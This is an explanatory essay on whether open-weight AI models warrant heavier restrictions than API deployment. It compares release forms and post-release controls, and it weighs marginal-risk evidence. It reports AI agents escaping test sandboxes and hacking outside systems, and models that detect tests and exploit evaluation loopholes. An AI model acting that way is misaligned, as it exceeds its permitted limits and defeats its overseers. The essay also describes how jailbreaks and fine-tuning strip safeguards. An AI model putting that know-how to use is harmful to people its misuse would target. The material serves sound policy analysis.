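# Whether the higher risk of released AI model weights justifies heavier restrictions

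## Released weights, API access and the restrictions in question

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone may download. Weights are the numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model gives useful answers. There are hundreds of billions of them, sometimes trillions. People can learn little about how a model will behave by inspecting its weights, but anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model and change it. Some developers instead keep the weights on their own servers and offer API deployment, in which customers send requests through an application programming interface (API) and receive only the model's answers.

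Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies people have made or see what they do with them. A company that serves its model over an API can watch for misuse, correct faults and withdraw the model. Whether this difference justifies stricter rules for open-weight models became a prominent political dispute in 2026. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies then signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), begins with the history of open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. Anthropic, which sells access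 to its closed models, was the most prominent company not to sign.

The dispute also has a national side. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

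### What a download gives its holder

An open-weight model is not necessarily open-source. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch, though they seldom need to. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that the weights matter most for governance because they hold the result of the expensive training process and are enough to adapt the model to new purposes.

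Anyone who holds a model's weights can run it privately, as often as their hardware allows. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a comparatively small set of examples, and share the original or altered version with anyone else. These abilities have ordinary uses, and *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) mentions privacy for sensitive data, unrestricted adaptation and the assurance that the same version of the model will stay available. But malicious users get the same privacy, and some users tamper with the model by removing safeguards or adding harmful abilities.

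Large models are expensive to run. Solaiman and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, at about $25,000 each, even with its weights rounded to a lower precision. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, needed eight of the larger H200 chips, which together cost $256,000, not including servers. Renting such machines is often easier than buying them, and small models derived from a DeepSeek model ran on a personal computer.

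With API deployment, the provider supplies the machines and usually charges by the amount of text processed. Every request passes through the provider's systems, so it can require users to identify themselves, limit their usage, screen requests and answers, keep logs, block accounts or shut the model down. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model, but only on the provider's servers. However, the provider may see customers' confidential material and may change the model without notice.

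### The spectrum of release

Several arrangements lie between a public API and a public download. The idea that these arrangements form a gradient comes from the researcher Irene Solaiman, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces how others have used it. Toby Shevlane proposed "structured access", in which developers offer a model's abilities only through interfaces that let them enforce rules and revoke permission. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues recommended against unrestricted release of the most capable models and suggested staged or gated release instead. Restricted access is the general term for arrangements between full release and withholding the model entirely.

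| Form of release | Who holds the weights | Control that remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| API deployment | The provider | Screening, logging, repair, blocking users, withdrawal |
| Vetted access | The provider, or approved users under contract | The same over an API; only contract terms where weights change hands |
| Custody by a third party | An outside body that runs the model for others | The custodian can screen, block and withdraw |
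| Gated download | Anyone who accepts the terms | A record of who accepted, and legal action for breach |
| Full release | Anyone | None over copies already made |

Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because of the model's cybersecurity abilities and offered vetted access instead, according to Zhang (2026) in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. The developers of the Swiss model Apertus chose a gated download. Users must agree to an acceptable-use policy, and the download page records their agreement, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026). Custody is still mostly a proposal. The closest example is a provision in one draft treaty that would have developers give international inspectors copies of certain models on request, though the developers would also keep their own copies.

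Some steps along this spectrum are larger than others. Zhang puts the critical boundary at the point where the weights become publicly available, because the developer then simultaneously loses every means of intervening. A gated download falls on the open side of that boundary, because a person who has accepted the terms can give the file to someone who has not. The terms are also hard to enforce at a distance. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Özcan and colleagues report that Chinese users allegedly used them for military purposes.

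### Restrictions in order of weight

The lightest requirement a government can impose is disclosure, where a developer publishes information about a model and its testing or reports a large training run to the authorities. The European Union's AI Act sets additional obligations for models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. A US executive order of 2023 required reports above 10²⁶ FLOP until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that all regimes of this kind share a gap, because their duties begin with the training run and none applies to what people later do with the finished model.

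Pre-release testing is a heavier restriction, since a bad result may stop a launch. Open-weight developers have sometimes been treated more leniently on this. The private review of new models that the US government set up in August 2026 appears to leave out open-weight models, according to people familiar with the process cited in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). That would exempt the Chinese releases that most worry US officials.

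A government could also require a delay between offering a model over an API and publishing its weights. Moonshot did something like this voluntarily with Kimi K3, opening hosted access on 16 July 2026 and publishing the weights eleven days later (*Who Does Withholding Delay?*, 2026). A compulsory delay of some months would give the developer and outside testers time to see how people misuse the model while someone can still switch it off.

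Under licensing, a developer cannot lawfully publish weights until an authority permits it, and so has to make the case for release. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under American law, and argues that any licensing regime should include free-speech protections either way. Compulsory custody goes further than licensing, because the developer must leave the weights with an approved body and the public can use the model only through that body.

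Prohibition is the heaviest restriction, and its effect depends on what the law forbids. A ban on publishing weights applies to developers, while a ban on possessing or using them applies to everyone who has a copy. In July 2026 some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on the use of Chinese open-weight models by American companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected in *Our position on open-weights models* that this would do nothing to prevent cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether anyone could implement a ban on open-weight models at all.

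### Models above an agreed compute cap

The choice among these restrictions is hardest under an international agreement with a compute cap, a limit on the computation used to train a model. No such agreement is in force, but researchers have drafted several. The drafts limit computation because inspectors can measure it, whereas nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the proposed caps, which differ by a factor of a thousand, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

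A cap at the lower end comes too late for many models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It estimates that 50 to 100 models had passed that mark by mid-2025, and the number can only have risen since. DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is one of them. The parties must therefore decide whether the owners of such models may still run them, train them further, sell access to them or publish their weights.

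Proposals differ widely in how they treat released weights and API access. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would have states prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of any system above 10²⁴ FLOP, with no exemption for existing ones. This would outlaw commercial APIs and downloaded copies alike. Scher and colleagues would let companies keep running services such as ChatGPT in data centres where inspectors check that nobody is using the chips for forbidden training, and would let owners train an old model further by up to 10²³ FLOP. They accept that states cannot feasibly stop people from using weights that are already public, and try only to prevent large modifications.

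The draft would require chips to be in monitored facilities only if a cluster exceeded the computing speed of 16 H100s or their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes. DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with three times the capped amount of compute, runs on eight H200s. These have 1,128 gigabytes of memory and about half the permitted speed, so their owner could lawfully run the model without monitoring. An owner of 16 H100s could also fine-tune a model for about a week before reaching 10²² FLOP, when a training run would need approval.

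Larger models would be harder to run unobserved. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1,400 gigabytes even at four bits each, so its users would normally need a declared facility. But inspectors there would mainly look for forbidden training, and Scher and colleagues concede that it is much harder to verify that an existing model is not doing dangerous work.

An owner who wants permission to keep serving such a model over an API can offer to keep logs, screen requests and stop the service when the authorities order it to. Miotti lists withdrawing API access among the emergency measures that states should prepare and test, and Scher and colleagues mention that the parties could deny API access to countries outside the agreement. A developer who wants to publish the weights of an equally capable model cannot meet these conditions, because nobody can carry them out after publication.

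### What "heavier" can mean

People who argue over heavier restrictions on open-weight models often mean different kinds of restriction. The simplest kind is a separate rule, such as a licence that only publishers of weights need or a ban that applies only to them. Defenders of such a rule have to show that publication itself is a relevant difference between two otherwise similar models.

A government could also apply the same tests and the same kind of limit to all developers, but set the danger threshold lower for open weights. If testers found that a model gave some but not decisive help to a person trying to make a pathogen, the regulator might let its developer offer it through a filtered API but not release its weights.

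Finally, a rule that doesn't mention open weights can still burden the developers who publish them more than others. For example, an API provider can comply with a duty to withdraw a dangerous model within a day of an official order, but for a publisher of weights the duty amounts to a ban on publishing. The drafters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models met a milder form of this problem. They recommend the same core safety measures for open and closed models, but recognise that developers can hardly monitor an open model after release. Their solution, as Özcan and colleagues describe it, is for open developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to downstream users.

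Amodei's position shows why it helps to distinguish these meanings. In the Anthropic statement, he grants that open-weight models may carry higher risk, but he rejects a ban on the category and asks for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He thinks the tests should determine whether open models are in fact more dangerous. This rule is neutral between open and closed models, but it could still keep more open models off the market, particularly if testers try to remove a model's safeguards before they judge it.

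Two fairness objections apply to heavier restrictions in any of these senses. The first is that developers deserve equal treatment, so a company that publishes its weights should have no more obligations than a competitor that keeps an equally capable model behind an API. The second is that states which did little to create the danger and depend on downloadable models should not bear the largest share of the burden of reducing it. This objection is based on common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), the principle that all states share a duty to address a common problem, but that how much each owes depends on its contribution to the problem and its capability.

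## What a developer can no longer do once weights are public

Both objections depend on how much control a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights instead of offering the model through an API. If API providers have little control in practice, the difference can't justify heavier restrictions on open-weight developers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) explains the difference in technical detail. The team of 22 includes researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The paper credits open weights with spreading both research and power more widely, but finds that the methods closed developers use to reduce risk offer no reliable assurance once anyone can download the model.

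The table compares the usual controls before and after release.

| Control | Over an API | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | The provider runs them on every exchange | Whoever runs the model can switch them off |
| Refusals trained into the model | Users can try to get round them, but the provider may notice | Users can try unobserved, or train the refusals away |
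| Identity checks | The provider can require them before giving access | At most a record of who downloaded the official copy |
| Logs | The provider can search everyone's use | None that the developer can see |
| Account bans | The provider can cut off an abuser | No equivalent |
| Patches | Reach every user at once | Reach the users who choose to install them |
| Withdrawal | Ends all use of the provider's service | Ends official downloads but leaves existing copies |

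### Filters, identity checks and logs

Filters are separate programs that check requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. A developer can publish its filters with the weights, which Casper and colleagues consider very valuable. A company that builds a homework app for children, for instance, would probably want them. But it is trivially easy for anyone who runs the model to turn the filters off, so after release they can't stop people who don't want them.

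Identity checks only work while the provider controls access to the model. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at breaking into software, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. When Z.ai, the Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI, announced its open-weight model GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Two weeks later, it published the model's 320 billion weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them for almost any purpose.

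Casper and colleagues list staged release as one of five kinds of safeguard that deserve more research, but it only delays the developer's loss of control over the model. The choice of early users also limits what the developer can learn. Security firms, for example, can discover what a model can do, but the developer can learn little from their behaviour about how criminals would use it.

Logs allow a developer to notice misuse that its filters missed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to study attempts to get round the model's safeguards, a policy some customers dislike. No one has comparable records for an open-weight model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote, but no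 one can tell from a download count who is running the model or what they are doing with it. The same people may download it many times, and others may get their copies elsewhere.

Researchers are working on ways to trace where a modified model came from and how people use it. These methods might help investigators after an attack, but they wouldn't let the developer stop the next one.

### Patches and withdrawal

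On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, and outside testers found that it encouraged self-harm. OpenAI began to restore the previous version three days later. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI could not have recalled if someone had discovered a similar fault.

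OpenAI could still have published a corrected version of gpt-oss-120b and asked people to switch. Many would have, since most users don't want to run a faulty model. But people who preferred the old version could have kept it, and others might never have heard of the correction. Developers also tend to build on each other's versions of open-weight models. One adapts the original, another adapts that version, and a third builds it into a product, often in a different country. Correcting the original does not fix these later versions unless someone repeats the work on each one.

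A far more drastic use of provider control came on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received a US government export control directive to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company decided that it could comply only by switching off both models for all customers, and announced the same day that it was doing so. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 was a commercial product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

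No government could take a model completely out of use once its weights are public. It could order Hugging Face to delete the files and cloud companies to stop offering the model, and Casper and colleagues accept that such steps can make a model much less accessible. But existing copies would remain in use.

The June shutdown also shows that users can lose access to a model when a provider controls it. By Anthropic's account, officials gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company says a demonstration it reviewed exposed a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. If this is accurate, many people lost a tool for a weak reason. Someone running a downloaded model does not face that risk, which helps explain why governments and companies outside the United States value open weights. Anthropic objected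 to the lack of a transparent process based on technical facts, but did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models.

### How long built-in safeguards last

Some safeguards are part of the model itself. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and this tendency remains when the weights are released. GLM-5.3 became a prominent test of how well such refusals prevent misuse. It suited the test because it was nearly as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that, in one set of tests, the model built working exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw, in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 was still well behind the newer Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's own figures, in which GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on an exploit-building benchmark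 and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

In a study for Anthropic, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In simulated attacks, simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with Anthropic's safeguards. The team concluded that Z.ai's lax safeguards significantly increase the hacking ability available to malicious people, but added that defenders can use the model too.

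Independent evidence is useful here because Anthropic sells a competing product. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular gave the officially released version of GLM-5.3 thirteen scenarios, each requiring it to plan and carry out a multi-stage attack on a simulated network. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once. Irregular had never recorded a stronger result for an open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own tests on 30 October and found that the model was more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). The Japanese result concerns the model's ability, while Irregular's also supports Anthropic's claims about the safeguards. The programmer who writes at jyn.dev noted that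 Anthropic has a financial reason to warn people off open models, but still thought the company was right in this case.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, was less convinced. He pointed out that by 6 October, more than a month after the weights became public, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. According to Blanco, Lambert thinks this weakens the case for a ban on open models. His point is reasonable against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and investigators often learn which model an attacker used from the provider's logs. Nobody keeps such logs for private copies, so the absence of known attacks is weaker evidence for GLM-5.3 than it would be for a model behind an API.

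Another limitation of Anthropic's comparison is that the hosted model had several layers of protection, while Z.ai had apparently made little effort to protect GLM-5.3, the downloadable one. Z.ai could have trained it to refuse more firmly, so the results cannot show how much of the gap is due to publishing the weights and how much to Z.ai's choices.

Studies of tampering start with models that have reasonable safeguards and measure how long these last. They generally find that refusals are easy to remove. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident, even when users only want to adapt a model to their work.

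Developers have tried to go further than refusals by making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge after training. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested leading unlearning methods against a range of attacks and found that fine-tuning could undo even the best ones within 16 steps, each a single small adjustment of the weights. Training a model from scratch takes many thousands of steps. Unlearning had evidently suppressed the knowledge without removing it from the weights.

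Another approach is tamper-resistant training, in which developers simulate attacks during training and adjust the model until those attacks stop working. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reported safeguards that withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. But *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined methods of this type and found that small changes to the attack were often enough to defeat them. An attacker with a copy of the weights can keep trying new attacks. The second paper also warned that developers can easily overestimate how durable a safeguard is, because they can only test the attacks they think of.

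The most durable protection so far comes from removing dangerous material before training begins, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data filtered to remove texts related to biological threats. They then tried to teach the models the missing subject, using up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. The filtering made this substantially harder, and its protection lasted more than ten times as long as that of earlier methods applied after training. The team saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

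Filtering also has limits. The models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. They were also small, about a fiftieth of the size of GLM-5.3, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models would need much more extensive filtering. One attempt at filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed, so it is hard to tell why one attempt works and another fails. From the studies so far, filtering seems able to keep a whole field of science out of a model, but it does not seem to produce lasting refusals or remove narrow topics.

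Filtering training data is the most durable safeguard for open weights, but it is perhaps least useful for hacking, the ability that caused most of the controversy in 2026. Attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, and a model that knows nothing about software flaws cannot help anyone fix them. Z.ai did the opposite of filtering and had GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks to get better at finding vulnerabilities.

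Casper and colleagues do not expect any method to make a model tamper-proof. They write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough data and fine-tuning, so developers can only try to make this expensive. That could still be worthwhile, because a safeguard that takes a large sum of money and months of expert work to remove would stop most individuals, though probably not a government.

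### Where API control fails

API providers cannot rely completely on their safeguards either. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, its own staff, outside companies and the American and British governments spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's protections. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Still, the company suspects that no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant, and it expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. It tries to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and it monitors customers so that it can quickly shut down the attacks that succeed. An open-weight developer can also try to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, but it cannot monitor the people running its model or shut down their attacks.

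Monitoring often catches misuse only after it has begun. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 of the accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Nobody knows how many malicious accounts escaped notice. According to Futurism's *You're a Red Teamer, Claude*, the company discovered in 2025 that hackers were using Claude in a large operation, and it spent the next ten days mapping what they had done and banning accounts as it identified them. It could also notify affected organisations and pass intelligence to the authorities. But a banned user can open a new account elsewhere or download an open-weight model.

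Customers can tamper even with some closed models by using the fine-tuning services that providers sell. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) undid the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo this way with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. But unlike a developer that has released its weights, a provider can respond by inspecting the training data that customers submit, deleting an altered model or no longer selling the service.

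If someone steals the weights of a closed model, the developer has no more control over that copy than if it had published them. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) lists 38 distinct ways an attacker might steal weights, some of which would be very hard to block if the attacker were a well-resourced state. People with legitimate access can also leak weights. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers only, and about a week later somebody posted the weights online. Giving weights to vetted users or a custodian therefore adds risk, because each additional holder is another possible source of a leak.

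A thief might keep a stolen model secret to preserve its advantage, in which case far fewer people could misuse the model than after a public release. However, the thief would probably be more capable than an ordinary criminal, so theft may give the weights to the people a developer most wants to keep them from.

A competitor can also copy some of a model's capabilities without its weights by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. After Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, researchers at the company Graphistry suggested that it might be an illegal distillation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The suggestion is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

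People also disagree about how much distillation can transfer. A White House memorandum of April 2026 stated that models made through unauthorised distillation do not match the full performance of the originals and only seem comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this was true until a few months earlier but no longer always holds, and gives the hacking ability of GLM-5.1 as an example. If Lebovic is right, a provider can still control its own model after others have copied what it can do. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that the best open-weight model was only six to seven months behind the closed ones in hacking. Distillation may not be the main reason the gap is so small, since open-weight developers also do their own research.

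A closed model can cause harm before any customer has used it. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both revealed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked into outside systems, and that independent researchers described the open-weight Kimi K3 escaping from a sandbox. One of the systems that OpenAI's models broke into belonged to Hugging Face. The two companies had sole possession of their closed models, but this did not stop the break-ins because they had failed to isolate the tests properly. Stricter rules for released weights would not have prevented these break-ins.

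Anthropic's later search of its logs shows both their value and their limits. The company used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and it disclosed three incidents on 30 July. Some relevant transcripts were missing from that set. In August, while preparing material for the evaluator METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then extended the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Anthropic had overlooked a break-in for about seven months, but because it had kept the records, it could eventually find the incident and inform those affected. Independent testers of an open-weight model can keep records of their own tests, but the developer has no way to collect the records of everyone else who runs the model.

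### How large the difference is

A developer that releases its weights gives up much of its control, mostly over what it can do after something has gone wrong. Neither kind of developer can reliably prevent misuse in advance, but an API provider can limit the damage once it discovers a problem. An open-weight developer has to find every serious problem before publication, which is becoming more difficult. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, notes that models now more often distinguish between tests and real use, and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. The ability to correct mistakes later matters more when testing is less reliable.

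How much the developer's loss of control matters also depends on who is using the model. It makes little practical difference when an ordinary business downloads a model, because the business will usually keep the safeguards and install updates. It matters much more with a determined attacker, who may well get past a hosted model's safeguards but risks detection with each attempt and can lose access halfway through an attack. With a private copy, the attacker can make unlimited attempts to remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot undo a successful one.

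Keeping weights behind an API helps a developer limit misuse only if it uses the controls an API allows. A company that offers an API but keeps no logs, accepts anonymous customers and ignores reports of abuse may have little more influence over its users than a publisher of weights. A rule that treated API deployment as safe would reward such a company for controls it never applies. A regulator would do better to ask which controls a provider operates and how quickly it responds to misuse.

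After release, other companies may take over part of the developer's role in controlling a model. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can filter requests, keep logs and ban customers just as the original developer could. Businesses that run a model themselves can supervise it too. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly broke an explicit instruction not to reproduce memorised code, and advised operators to monitor the model's reasoning and actions as well as its answers. But supervision depends on operators being willing to provide it, and attackers can choose a careless host or rent machines and run the model themselves.

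How easily users can escape monitoring depends on the model's size. At eight bits per weight, GLM-5.3 takes up about 320 gigabytes, which fits on one server with eight H100 chips. Its users, like those of DeepSeek-V3, could therefore escape monitoring under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Inspectors and hosting companies would have a better chance of noticing who runs a model as large as Kimi K3. In both cases the developer loses control at publication, but governments may still have some control over the machines that run the largest models.

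## How much danger a release adds

Giving up control of a model matters most when the model can help people do harm that they could not have done anyway. If an equally capable model is already on the internet, a developer that publishes another gives attackers little that is new. The extra harm that a release makes possible, beyond what existing models and other technologies already allow, is its marginal risk:

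marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm in the baseline case

The baseline is what the analyst thinks would happen without the release. People who agree on what a model can do may still disagree about its marginal risk because they assume different baselines.

### The argument from marginal risk

The idea of measuring the danger a release adds developed around the beginning of 2024. The US president had ordered a report on the risks and benefits of open models, and the European Union had partly exempted them from its newly negotiated AI Act. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes a policy brief in which Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and others asked people to compare open models with closed ones or with existing technologies. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues then turned this advice into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open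 Foundation Models* (2024). Some of that paper's 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

The procedure has six steps. The analyst specifies the threat, including who the attacker is and what resources they have, then describes how large the risk is without open models and how society already defends against it. Next, the analyst presents evidence of the risk that open models add, estimates how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. The team checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete.

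The team's results varied by type of harm. It found considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop. It found little marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws. Attackers had used other tools for this for years, and the team knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. On biological weapons, it noted that the accurate information a model gave about pathogens was often already available online.

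The finding about software flaws is now out of date. It relied on the assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved, and in 2024 no open model could do what GLM-5.3 does. Kapoor and colleagues expected the answers to change as models changed, which is partly why they wanted analysts to write down their assumptions.

Opponents of restriction can use this work to argue that a release that adds little danger gives little reason to restrict it. Keeping a model off the internet prevents only the harm that would not have happened without its release. If attackers can already download something just as useful, they will use that instead, and the restriction mainly hurts legitimate users. This reasoning is sound if the comparison with what is already available is right, but Kapoor and colleagues did not offer their framework as a complete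 guide to release decisions. It does not weigh risks against benefits, and it cannot account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., August 2025), is probably the most detailed published attempt to measure marginal risk before a release. The researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with good engineers and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

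The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. The team then trained one version to answer biology questions with a web browser, using expert data and laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted mistakes. It trained another version on 264 competition-style hacking puzzles.

For comparison, the team used three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and OpenAI's closed model o3. In most of the biology tests, o3 ran without its refusals.

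| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point ahead | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols | Behind | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long questions about biological threats | Behind | About level with all three |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | Behind | Clearly ahead |
| Four tests by the non-profit SecureBio, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 |
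| Professional-level hacking puzzles | About 3 points behind | No comparison |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which gives results for the release version of the model, also puts o3 slightly ahead on unwritten laboratory knowledge, so the one-point lead probably means little. Every model scored above 63% on the unwritten-knowledge test, the 80th percentile among experts with doctorates. But none matched the median expert's score of 42% in correcting published protocols, and every model scored zero in simulated attacks on whole networks.

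OpenAI concluded that even the altered model stayed below its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might slightly increase biological risk but would not significantly advance what was already available.

The study probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over other open models, because the team did not fine-tune those models. But it may have understated what a patient attacker could get gpt-oss to do, because the team used small training sets and simple tools. OpenAI was also judging its own product, though it asked three outside reviewers to examine the method and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations.

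### Which baseline to use

The marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss fell while OpenAI was still testing it, because other developers released new models. At first OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally stronger. Then Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI found that they were competitive with it.

When several developers have similar models ready, each can correctly say that its own release will add almost no danger once the others have released theirs. But if they all release their models for that reason, the releases together may add a great deal of danger.

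In effect, the comparison with o3 also assumes that the safeguards on an API always fail. Wallace and colleagues used o3 without refusals to represent the most an attacker could get from a closed model by tricking it or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. Kapoor and colleagues warn against the opposite assumption, that closed models are safe, and want analysts to examine how well their safeguards work. A monitored o3 is less useful to an attacker than an unmonitored one, so comparing the scores understates the danger that gpt-oss added.

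Analysts also need to agree on a baseline to compare their results, and Zhang notes that shared baselines are often difficult to establish. One way to choose a baseline is to ask what the decision-maker can change. A developer considering a single release can't change which models other companies publish. A national government can stop its own companies from publishing weights, but not foreign ones. Since most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, an American ban on publishing weights would remove little danger as long as Chinese companies continued to publish theirs.

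The parties to an international agreement decide together whether any covered developer may publish model weights, so they cannot justify one release by pointing to others they could also have prevented. Their baseline should be a world in which models that are already public stay public and anything more capable remains behind APIs. Against that baseline, publishing the weights of a stronger model could add a lot of danger.

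A compute cap increases the danger that a release adds. Without a cap, a developer that publishes a leading model makes an ability public some months before somebody else would have. Under a cap that works, nobody is allowed to train an equivalent, so without the release the ability might have stayed behind APIs for years. It could still spread if developers learned to reach the same level with less computation. But an agreement would gain little by restricting the weights of a model no better than those already in circulation, even if that model was above the cap.

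### How far open models trail closed ones

Outside such an agreement, the danger a release adds depends on how soon open models catch up with closed ones. Researchers usually estimate this lag by finding the earliest closed model that performed as well as a given open one.

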